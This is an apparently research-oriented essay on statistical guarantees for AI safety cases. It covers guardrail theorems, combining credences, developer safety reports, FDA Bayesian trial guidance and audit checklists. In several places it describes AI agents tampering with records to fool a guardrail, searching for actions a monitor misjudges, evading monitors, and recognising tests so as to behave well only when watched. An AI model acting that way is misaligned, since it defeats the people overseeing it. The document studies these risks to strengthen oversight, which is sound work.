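A run-time guarantee may limit false alarms rather than missed dangers. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that accumulates evidence that a coding agent needs help, for example because it keeps repeating an action that fails. The null hypothesis is that the run needs no intervention, so the main error limit applies to false alarms. In a test on software repairs, the rule stopped 13.64% of the runs that should have continued and reduced the text the agent processed by 34%. The paper also proves a bound on missed problems, which depends on how clearly the rule separates good runs from bad ones. A safety case would have to rely on that second bound, since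 few false alarms don't imply few missed dangers.

### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

Calibration can't help much with an action unlike any in the record. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging such actions with theories about how the world works. Each theory predicts what the system will observe and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Bayes' rule updates the credence in each theory as observations arrive.

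They compare the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. Following the majority is dangerous if the member who is right is in a minority that expects harm. Following the most worried member is safe but could prevent almost any action. Their compromise is to follow the most worried member who could still plausibly be right.

Suppose three theories remain for an action.

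| Theory | Credence | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is routine | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The action sometimes breaks a service | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| The action deletes shared data | 1% | 50% | 0.0050 |

The products add up to 0.77%, which is the ordinary Bayesian probability of harm, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action. The first rule that Bengio and colleagues propose instead selects the theory with the largest product, the third, and uses its 50% probability of harm, so the guardrail would block the action.

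The first theorem assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. With enough observations, credence in the true theory exceeds credence in every other theory. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of credence and probability of harm. Since the selected theory then has no more credence than the true one, its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true probability, so the guardrail can't underestimate the risk. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee already applies.

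An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. The second theorem drops the assumption of independence and uses Ville's inequality, which also limits false approvals with e-processes. Credence in the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the true theory starts with 1% credence and δ is 5%, its credence has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%. The guardrail can therefore keep every theory with at least 0.05% credence and use the highest probability of harm among them. There is at least a 95% chance that this estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action.

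That 95% is a frequentist error guarantee for a Bayesian procedure, since it describes how often the procedure would fail if the true theory generated the data. Conformal risk control requires past and future cases to be exchangeable. This guarantee instead requires the true theory to be on the list and the designer to know a minimum for its prior credence. If the true theory had a prior credence of one in a million, the guardrail would have to keep every theory with a credence of at least 1 in 20 million. A long list will probably contain some theory at or above that threshold that predicts harm from almost anything.

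The paper also gives a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example this bound is 10 (0.005/0.0005), which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### An experiment with exploding machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten options, whose rewards depend on a hidden rule. If a reward exceeds a set level, an explosion ends the game, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 equally likely rules, so a 95% guarantee would require the guardrail to keep every rule whose credence is at least about 1 in 20,000, even in this small world.

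The experiment used 10,000 games of up to 25 choices for each setting. A guardrail based on the ordinary Bayesian average had no explosions with strict limits but many with loose ones. The cautious guardrail with a very low cut-off blocked nearly everything, so it had few explosions and earned little reward. With intermediate cut-offs, it performed about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes slightly better or slightly worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for the cautious guardrail, although it provides a guarantee that the average lacks.

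Even with a guardrail that used the true rule, there were many explosions when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every choice carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is 93%. Because risk accumulates, a limit on the risk of each action can still permit a large total risk. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

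Bengio and colleagues also address agents that tamper with the evidence. Under one theory, a variable tracks harm, and under another, it tracks recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can separate them. If an agent then hides some harm, the false record favours the second theory. Bengio and colleagues show that a guardrail with a low enough cut-off will probably keep both theories until the records first fail. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This protection may disappear after a successful attempt.

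### When the true theory is missing from the list

Both theorems fail if the true theory has zero prior credence. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an assessor who considers only two theories, such as a 60% and a 40% chance of heads. However many times the coin is tossed, the assessor's credence keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

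*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an undated draft post by an unnamed critic, objects mainly to this condition. To use the bound, someone would have to verify that the list contains a theory that describes the world accurately wherever harm is possible. The post argues that this is the original safety problem in another form, because a developer who could verify that much would hardly need the guarantee. It also notes that the proofs require a countable set of theories, meaning one whose members could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

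The first objection is strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data, credence still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth even when the true theory is not among those considered. But closeness depends on all the data, so a theory that predicts millions of ordinary events well can be the closest available and still be wrong about a rare catastrophe. The countability objection seems less serious in practice, because any theory that a computer can store belongs to a countable set. Conformal risk control doesn't use theories but faces a similar difficulty, since nobody can verify before deployment that future attacks will resemble the calibration cases.

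Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim in a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which isn't a direct reply to the post. They define safety relative to the Bayesian posterior instead of the true world, and argue that a suitable training process is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm compared with that posterior. Their argument doesn't cover whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. This answers a worry about deceptive predictors but not the objection about the missing theory.

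Another response is to make the list as broad as possible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) defends a prior that covers every conceivable environment. An agent with this prior can't rule out that an event it has never seen will lead to the worst possible outcome, so it has reason to avoid novel situations. The paper's theorem also depends on the prior weight of the true environment, and a broader prior leaves less weight for each environment. Under a standard prior over computer programs, a theory 1,000 bits long starts with a credence of about 1 in 10^301. If a guardrail used Bengio and colleagues' cut-off with that prior, it would have to take into account almost any theory that the data hadn't completely ruled out.

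The guardrail also has to compute its credences. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, which make errors. One open problem they list is how to stop an agent from finding actions whose danger the network underestimates. An agent that searches through many possible actions is likely to find any such actions, because the guardrail will let through those it has misjudged as safe.

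## Combining the evidence into a deployment decision

Test results and run-time limits each support one claim about a system, for example that its failure rate in a set of tests was below 1 in 1,000. A decision to release the system also requires that the attacks in the tests resemble real ones, that the grader recognises failures, and that the developer releases the same system it tested. A safety case combines these claims into an argument, and whoever approves the release has to judge the whole argument.

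### How much a test result supports a claim

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that steps in a safety case be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. The step from "3,000 tests without a failure" to "the deployed safeguards are safe enough" is not deductive, because the test attacks might have been too easy. The writer can repair it by adding a side claim that the tests are representative of deployment, but that claim needs its own evidence.

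Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. Strong evidence scores close to 1 and useless evidence scores 0. If safe systems fail 1 time in 10,000 and unsafe ones 1 time in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests score (0.741 − 0.050)/(0.741 + 0.050), or 0.87. If the unsafe systems are instead ones that recognise every test and behave well in it, the same result scores −0.15, because they are more likely than safe systems to produce it.

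Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such scores and prefer ratings like "low" and "high". Their example is a test oracle, which determines whether a test's outcome was correct. Engineers have validated the oracle thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed slightly since. That validation provides no evidence about the changed requirements. A developer whose automatic grader did well on last year's attacks has the same problem.

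An unresolved doubt, or defeater, leaves the claim it concerns unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, however good the rest of the argument is. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as residual after assessing the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its writers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

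### Seven parts of one argument

Barrett and colleagues applied this method to part of the cyber misuse case by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a developer will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within 7 days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within 1 day, the developer revises its safety case within 5 days, and it takes the model offline within 1 more day. Each needs a side claim that its evidence is relevant, making six statements in all, and a seventh rules out delays between the steps.

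An obvious defeater for the first of these claims is that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes succeed for years. Barrett and colleagues assumed for the exercise that only a minor doubt about the speed of detection remained. Even then, the developer would have to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has foreseen, and Assurance 2.0 has no method for this.

Two simple rules convert credences in the parts of an argument into a credence in its conclusion. The product rule multiplies the credences. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts each credence from 1 to get a doubt, then subtracts the total of the doubts from 1, with a minimum of zero. Barrett and colleagues tried both rules with made-up probabilities, including 60% for detection within a day. The product rule gave about 20%. The sum-of-doubts rule gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 1.

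They then calculated the credence p that each of the seven parts would need, if all were equal, for the conclusion to reach 95%. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is 99.29%. Under the product rule, p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The arithmetic is right. A longer argument needs higher credence in each part, about 99.9% with 50 parts.

However, Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe the sum of doubts as exact when the doubts are independent. In that case, the exact credence in the conclusion is the product of the credences in the parts. The sum is exact only if no two parts can be false together. Otherwise it gives a lower bound on the credence in the conclusion, however the parts depend on each other. If the parts are either all true or all false together, the credence in the conclusion equals the credence in any one part.

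| Credence in each of seven parts | No two can be false together | Independent | All true or all false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

In practice, the parts of a safety case often share a cause of failure. In this example, one underfunded team might be responsible for monitoring, revising the case and shutting down the model. Suppose each part has a credence of 95%, and 3 percentage points of the 5% doubt come from the possibility that this team fails, which would make all seven parts false. If the remaining doubts are independent, the credence in the conclusion is 84%, compared with 70% if all the doubts were independent.

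A shared cause has the opposite effect on backup safeguards, where harm occurs only if every layer fails. If four layers each miss 1 harmful action in 10, together they miss 1 in 10,000 when their misses are independent, but 1 in 10 when they all miss the same actions. An assessor who assumes independence is therefore usually too pessimistic about a chain of claims and too optimistic about backup safeguards.

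### A panel of language models

The credences in the parts of a safety case could come from the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tested a version in which all 50 experts were instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to experts whose estimates had changed least.

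To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues had it forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They found it better calibrated than the Metaculus community, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave fewer extreme probabilities. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the panellists disagreed more, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

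They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber case. It gave seven of them probabilities of 62–73%, including the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the possibility that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the estimates had standard deviations of 4–7 points, so the method is repeatable but not necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with separate experience.

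The validation also provides little evidence about credences as high as 99.3%. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.7% of claims rated at that level are false, the panel would need more than 400 resolved forecasts at that level with no mistakes. A newer model might forecast much better, but it would need the same check.

### Why an error rate can't go into the product

Suppose 3,000 clean tests give a safety case 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and an expert has 90% credence that the tests represent real attacks. Multiplying the two to report 85.5% would be a mistake, because the 95% describes how rarely unsafe systems pass the test, while the product rule needs the probability that this system is safe enough.

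Converting an error guarantee into a credence requires a prior and an assumption about how often safe systems pass. In the earlier examples, the same clean run raised a reviewer's credence that the system was safe from 10% to 62%, or from 50% to 94%. Anyone who multiplies the raw 95% as if it were a credence is in effect using something like a uniform prior, usually without defending it.

Even after the conversion, multiplying the credences can give the wrong answer, because a clean run is also evidence about the tests. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the attacks were so weak that any system would pass, and considers failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely. The clean run raises that 10% to 22%, and the credence that the tests were representative and the system is safe enough is then 73%. Multiplying the original 90% credence in the tests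 by the 94% credence that the system is safe enough if they were representative would give 84%.

Suppose a system has to meet seven limits, each with its own frequentist test, and every test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that breaks its limit. A system that breaks any limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing all seven tests, whether or not the tests are independent. By contrast, 95% credence in meeting each limit can leave only 65% credence in meeting all seven. But requiring a system to pass every test reduces power. If a safe system has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all seven only 21% of the time. This approach also works only for claims that someone can test repeatedly, which excludes a claim like "the company will shut the model down when it should".

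### Deciding by expected loss

A credence doesn't settle the decision until someone states what each outcome is worth. Suppose deploying a safe system gains 1 unit, deploying an unsafe one loses 1,000, and not deploying gains nothing. If p is the credence that the system is unsafe, deployment has a positive expected value only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000,

which means that p must be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The usual 95% standard would be right only if an unsafe deployment lost 19 times what a safe one gained.

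A fixed error limit can do very badly when approving an unsafe system does much more harm than approving a safe one does good. Suppose each safe approval gains 1 unit and each unsafe approval loses 1,000. Half of all submitted systems are safe and fail 1 time in 10,000, while the other half are unsafe and fail 1 time in 1,000. If the regulator approves every system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure, safe approvals gain an average of 0.37 units per submission and unsafe approvals lose 24.9. The regulator would do better to reject everything, even though the test approves at most 5% of unsafe systems.

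The table compares the fixed limit with the expected-loss rule for reviewers who consider only these two failure rates.

| Rule | Clean tests needed | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 passes | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit on false approvals | 2,995 | 5% | 74% |
| Expected loss, starting 90% sure of the lower rate | 5,232 | 0.5% | 59% |
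| Expected loss, starting 50% sure | 7,672 | 0.05% | 46% |
| Expected loss, starting 10% sure | 10,112 | 0.004% | 36% |

A frequentist could be equally strict by capping the false approval rate at 0.05%. But justifying 0.05% over 5% requires weighing the losses from wrong decisions and taking some view of how common unsafe systems are.

Another option is to deploy only if the expected value is positive under every prior the reviewer is willing to consider. If those priors all assign at least 50% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, this rule requires 7,672 clean tests, the same number as conservative Bayesian inference. If the reviewer allows every possible prior, no amount of evidence is enough, because one of those priors assigns 100% probability to the system being unsafe. The rule is therefore useful only once somebody has argued for excluding some priors.

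With a 0.1% threshold, a small doubt can also decide whether to deploy. A 2% credence that a model behaves well only under test is 20 times the threshold, and more clean tests cannot reduce it. A clean monitoring record could bring it below 0.1% only if the monitoring had a more than 95% chance of catching such a model, assuming it never raised false alarms.

The rule as stated counts 1.1 failures per 1,000 requests as a disaster and 0.9 as a success. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, a reviewer can drop the threshold and multiply the expected failure rate by the harm per failure. With a uniform prior, the expected rate after 3,000 tests without a failure is 1 in 3,002, or about 333 failures per million requests. But a 1% credence that the safeguards always fail in deployment would raise the expected rate to more than 1 in 100.

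### The case against one overall number

Many safety engineers distrust attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proposed methods sometimes give implausible results, and that their inventors usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. In separate interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed such methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

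The simple rules can also penalise careful work. Suppose a developer supports a claim in one broad step and an assessor gives it 97%. A more careful developer splits the same claim into three steps, and the assessor gives each one 98.5%. Multiplying these gives 95.6%, so the better argument gets the lower score. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise such a score by hand to reward the extra detail. That seems reasonable if the assessor is neutral, but a developer who wants approval could use the same adjustment to reach whatever threshold applies.

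Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid the worst of these problems because assessors apply probabilities only to arguments they have already judged sound, and because the sum-of-doubts rule is conservative. They still put little weight on the absolute value of the result, and recommend the method mainly for less critical systems and for comparing versions of an argument.

The numbers do work well for comparison. In the cyber example, raising the credence in detection from 60% to 90% would raise the product from about 20% to 30%. Raising the credence in revising the safety case from 90% to 100% would raise the product only to about 22%. A developer can see from this which doubt to work on first, even if all the inputs are rough. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters this way, while also considering how likely each one is to hold up and how much work it would take to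 resolve.

The expected-loss rule, however, needs an absolute probability. If nobody can tell 99% from 99.9%, a reviewer can't apply a 0.1% threshold with any precision. That is a good reason to distrust a reported 99.9%, but the reviewer still has to decide. A reviewer who approves the system without a number is still assuming that the risk is low enough.

### What developers publish

Developers' safety documents contain many figures, and most describe a single test or control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers a model's path from research through internal use to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or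 withhold a release if the evidence does not meet its standard.

The report's figures are mainly response times. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect that an agent in training had sent questions to an outside chatbot. A person began to investigate 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Such records are useful evidence for a claim like "the developer will take the model offline within a day". They also show that the 35 seconds, which begin only when someone gives the order, are a small part of the total response time.

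When OpenAI explained its decision to release Astra, it reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems in a test where the older model did so 56% of the time, though how strong this evidence is depends on the number of tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, which weakens one of the four layers.

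OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but its announcement gives no probability. To see what a number would involve, suppose that every jailbreak the model doesn't refuse would seriously help an attack unless another layer stopped it, and that the limit is 1 success in 1,000 attempts. The model lets through 8.5% of attempts, so the other layers could miss at most about 1 in 85 of those. A request that fools the model may also be good at fooling the classifiers behind it, so someone would have to measure the classifiers' miss rate on requests that got past the model, rather than on ordinary attacks.

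The phrase comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version leaves the decision to people. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Other developers have used similar language. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), Anthropic committed to explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind left approval of its response plans to internal councils. OpenAI may be a favourable example, since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks it first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and external testers.

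Leaving the decision to judgement is defensible when nobody can justify a precise credence that the system is safe. But the developer could still publish how much worse it considers releasing an unsafe system than delaying a safe one. If it considers it 1,000 times worse, release makes sense only with a credence in safety of at least about 99.9%. Readers can then compare that threshold with the evidence and the doubts that the developer chose to accept.

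## What a regulator can audit

A published threshold helps outsiders only if they can check the evidence behind it. Drug regulators have long faced this problem, because the company that runs a clinical trial usually also sells the drug. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on trials whose main analysis is Bayesian, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). *bayprior* (2026), a September paper on tools for choosing and checking priors, still refers to it as a draft. The guidance isn't binding, but it covers most of what an auditor of an AI safety case would want to see.

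### Three ways to set the standard

In a conventional drug trial, the FDA almost always wants at most a 2.5% chance of declaring a benefit if the drug has none. A Bayesian trial instead succeeds if the credence that the drug's effect exceeds some size is above a threshold c. The FDA's draft guidance describes three ways to choose c. For AI safeguards, the equivalent would be a credence above c that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

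A regulator can calibrate c, the credence cutoff, to a false approval rate. As shown earlier, if a developer starts from a uniform prior and checks the credence after every test, up to 10,000 tests, a borderline system passes a 95% cutoff about 12% of the time. Raising c to about 97.8% reduces that to 5%, but a system that never fails then needs about 3,800 tests to pass instead of 2,994. The calibrated c is chosen to produce the desired error rate, so it no longer expresses how sure the regulator wants to be. The FDA suggests this method for complex adaptive trials and for priors that contain no outside information.

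A regulator can also judge the credence directly. If the credence that a drug works is 98%, the regulator decides whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is small enough. This makes sense only if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. The FDA considers this approach suitable for trials that incorporate earlier data. For example, the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from recurring, included results from a previous trial in its main analysis. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

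The remaining option is to weigh benefits against harms, which can go as far as minimising expected loss. This approach would suit AI deployment well, but the draft covers it in only two short paragraphs. In a blog post on the draft, the statistician Witold Więcek welcomed the idea but found it hard to imagine a company designing a trial from so little advice.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call the draft a major break with the past because it no longer requires a limit on false positives when the prior is informative. By contrast, according to *bayprior*, a 2018 European Medicines Agency paper requires companies that extrapolate from adults to children to investigate the error rate of the resulting analysis.

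The boundary between the FDA's options is still vague. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that a biotechnology trade group asked the agency to say when it expects calibration and when calibration is optional. An AI regulator would need to settle this before any developer applied, because developers who could choose would presumably choose the easier standard. With the Beta(1, 4000) prior from earlier, a developer allowed to use its credence directly needs no tests, while one required to calibrate needs thousands.

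### What a company should submit

In its draft guidance, the FDA wants companies to specify the prior before the trial and justify it. They should list every source they used, every source they excluded and why, and the steps they took to avoid picking favourable studies. The FDA adds that deciding how much information to borrow from a trial before seeing that trial's results can help. An AI developer could do the same by deciding, before it tests the current version of a model, how much weight to give the results when it assesses the next version.

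Companies should also report how much the prior contributes, for instance as a share of the total evidence. After 3,000 real tests, that share would be 57% for Beta(1, 4000), 13% for the prior based on five earlier versions, and less than 0.1% for the uniform prior. The FDA warns that if adult data get full weight, a pediatric trial could meet the usual success criteria before enrolling any children. Similarly, if a company gives full weight to tests of an old model, a new model could meet the safety criteria before it is tested.

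Operating characteristics describe how often a decision rule errs under stated assumptions about the true state, and companies usually find them by simulation. For cases where the regulator doesn't require calibration, the draft separates the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the true effects in the simulation. Suppose a developer's analysis prior is the one from five earlier versions, which reaches 95% credence after about 2,100 clean tests. If half of all systems actually fail 1 time in 1,000 and half fail 1 time in 10,000, the rule approves 12% of the first group and 81% of the second, so 13% of its approvals are mistakes. If 90% of systems are in the first group, 58% of approvals are mistakes. An auditor who saw only the 95% credence could not tell how much it depended on the developer's view of its own past products.

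The draft advises against using the false positive rate to measure a prior's influence. It argues that a prior that assumes an effect is inconsistent with a calculation that assumes none, and that some methods borrow less from the prior when the new results look poor. But it also asks companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, including the case where the drug has no effect, and that simulation produces nearly the same number as the false positive rate. The number is worth publishing in a safety case because a reviewer who rejects the developer's prior still wants to know how a borderline system would fare.

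The FDA's sceptical priors express doubt about very large benefits. The draft says they haven't been standard practice but could be appropriate after several similar drugs have failed. They can also replace a stricter cutoff in trials that analyse results early, since a sceptical prior offsets early results that look good by chance. The closest equivalent in a safety case is a prior that gives little weight to failure rates near zero, such as Beta(2, 198). This prior requires 4,543 tests without a failure, which a borderline system has a 1.1% chance of achieving.

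A sceptical prior doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports a simulated trial in which a prior centred on the response rate without the treatment cut the false positive rate from 14% to 8%, which is still more than three times the FDA's usual limit.

After the trial, the company should repeat its analysis with other reasonable priors and submit documented code, software versions and the random seeds needed to reproduce the results. Al-Faruque reports that PhRMA, the drug industry's main US lobby group, thinks the paperwork could discourage companies from using even uninformative priors, which have fewer assumptions to justify. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that companies can't always hand over raw data or algorithms. AI developers would probably say the same about model weights and lists of successful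 attacks.

### Does calibration muddle the decision?

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who has worked for the FDA, argues that regulators should not calibrate Bayesian analyses to error rates. His example in *Wedding Bayesian and Frequentist Designs Created a Mess* (2023) is a trial of a treatment for severe asthma in 297 patients. The plan used a flat prior, and the trial would succeed if the credence that the treatment worked reached 99% at the single interim analysis or 96.4% at the end. The designers chose these cutoffs to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

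Patients enrolled so quickly that nobody had time to do the interim analysis. The final credence was 96%, which was below the cutoff, so the trial failed. If no interim analysis had been planned, a cutoff of about 95% would have given the same 5% limit, and the trial would have succeeded. An FDA advisory committee voted 6–1 for approval anyway, largely because treated patients made far fewer emergency visits.

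A red team could have the same problem. Suppose it plans to check the results continually, using the calibrated cutoff of 97.8%, but its software runs 3,400 tests in one batch before anyone looks. If all the tests are clean, the credence is 96.7% and the system fails, even though 2,995 clean tests would have been enough if the team had planned to look only once.

Harrell's example is a stronger argument against a rigid cutoff than against calibration. Because nobody looked early, the trial used only 3.6 of its 5 percentage points of permitted error. Frequentist methods can adjust the final cutoff when the schedule of looks changes, and an e-process doesn't depend on a schedule.

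His deeper objection, which follows from the likelihood principle, is that an error rate depends on results that might have occurred but didn't. Mayo (2021), in *I. A principled disagreement*, agrees that it does but sees this as a problem for strict Bayesians, who have no place for error rates. Error rates are worth having because a pass means little if the procedure would readily have passed a bad product too.

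Much of this dispute depends on the choice of prior. Harrell himself thinks the flat prior in the asthma trial was unreasonable, because it made enormous benefits and enormous harms as probable as no effect. As with optional stopping, the rule's error rate is a firmer basis for a decision when nobody believes the prior. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) finds that Bayesian and frequentist decision rules are equivalent with uninformative priors, so the usual corrections for repeated looks at the data work for both. Harrell's argument is much stronger when there is good evidence for an informative prior.

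A regulator also has to treat applicants consistently. One commenter on Więcek's post notes that reviewers change over time and bring different priors, a source of inconsistency that a fixed error rate avoids. But Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which the agency didn't consistently cite its earlier reasoning, and some later approvals rested on new interpretations of old evidence. They think explicit priors would make such decisions more consistent than informal judgement does.

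Harrell also complains, in *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), that calibrated trials with repeated looks stop "way, way too late". Delay harms patients who are receiving the worse treatment. An automated red team could easily run the extra 800 or so tests in the calibrated example, so this complaint has less force for AI.

### What doesn't carry over from drug trials

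Most of the FDA's requests would work for AI with little change. An auditor can ask any developer for a dated prior, a list of excluded evidence, simulations and code, but the likelihood is harder to audit.

Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random, which makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Gelman responds to the worry that Bayesian methods give up this benefit by pointing out that randomisation justifies the likelihood. Red teams can sample attacks at random from a list, but not from the attacks that will occur next year. A model can also change its behaviour when it detects a test, whereas trial participants don't change their response to a drug in the same way when they suspect that a regulator is watching.

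Failed drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and hundreds of patients, but an AI developer can run and discard ten test campaigns in a night. The developer may also update a model every few weeks, whereas an approved drug stays the same compound. But AI auditors can rerun the tests on the same system, which is a large advantage.

One reader of Gelman's post asked why a regulator would let a company choose its own prior, and described this as a conflict of interest more than a problem of subjectivity. Gelman replied that companies already choose the data model and the effect size used to plan a trial, and that all of these choices need vetting. This is a fair reply, but only a regulator with enough power and staff could do the vetting.

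### Eight things to check

The table lists what an auditor of a safety case could examine under each approach.

| Item | For an error guarantee | For a credence | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log | Does it include every campaign, even abandoned ones? | The same | Tests on machines that don't write to the log |
| Sampling frame (the list from which testers draw attacks) | Did testers draw from it as planned? | The same, and does it resemble the lists behind the prior? | Attacks that nobody listed |
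| Definition of failure | Does a dated version exist from before testing? | The same, and did earlier tests use it? | Definitions the developer tried and dropped |
| Stopping rule | Is there a dated plan, or an e-process on the full log? | Needed for some standard priors and for judging selective reporting | Informal decisions to stop |
| Prior | Not needed | What are its sources, exclusions and weight? | Whether anybody believes it |
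| Likelihood | Are the attacks distinct, and how often does the grader miss a failure? | The same | Whether the model behaves differently in use |
| Code | Does it reproduce the p-value or bound? | Does it reproduce the posterior? | Whether the released system matches the tested one |
| Rerun | Does the system pass new tests? | How far do new results change the odds? | Whether the model recognises the auditor's tests |

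The prior is the only item a frequentist can skip entirely. A Bayesian can usually skip the stopping rule if the log is complete, but an auditor has to establish that it is. Timestamps and cryptographic hashes can show that nobody altered an entry later, but not that every test has an entry. To look for missing tests, the auditor can compare the log with records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills. If the developer ran ten campaigns and submitted one, the test system should have used about ten times as much computing as the logged tests needed. A few dozen missing tests would use too little computing to stand out from ordinary use.

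Spot checks of the results are unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 3 of 3,000 tests logged as clean were really failures. An auditor would have to reread about 1,900 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Rereading all 3,000 would make more sense, and would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

An auditor of the likelihood should ask for simulations under several assumptions. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) reports that the false positive rate in simulated trials depended on how common the outcome was among untreated patients, and could be highest at a value other than the one the designers had assumed. A calibrated cutoff therefore limits errors only over the range that somebody checked. The next table applies the same idea to 3,000 clean tests and a limit of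 1 failure in 1,000.

| Assumption about the tests | Chance that a borderline system passes | Credence that the system is safe enough, from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests and a perfect grader | 5% | 95% |
| The grader misses 1 failure in 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 300 ideas with ten rewordings each, which always succeed or fail together | 74% | 26% |
| The model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those | 74% | 26% |

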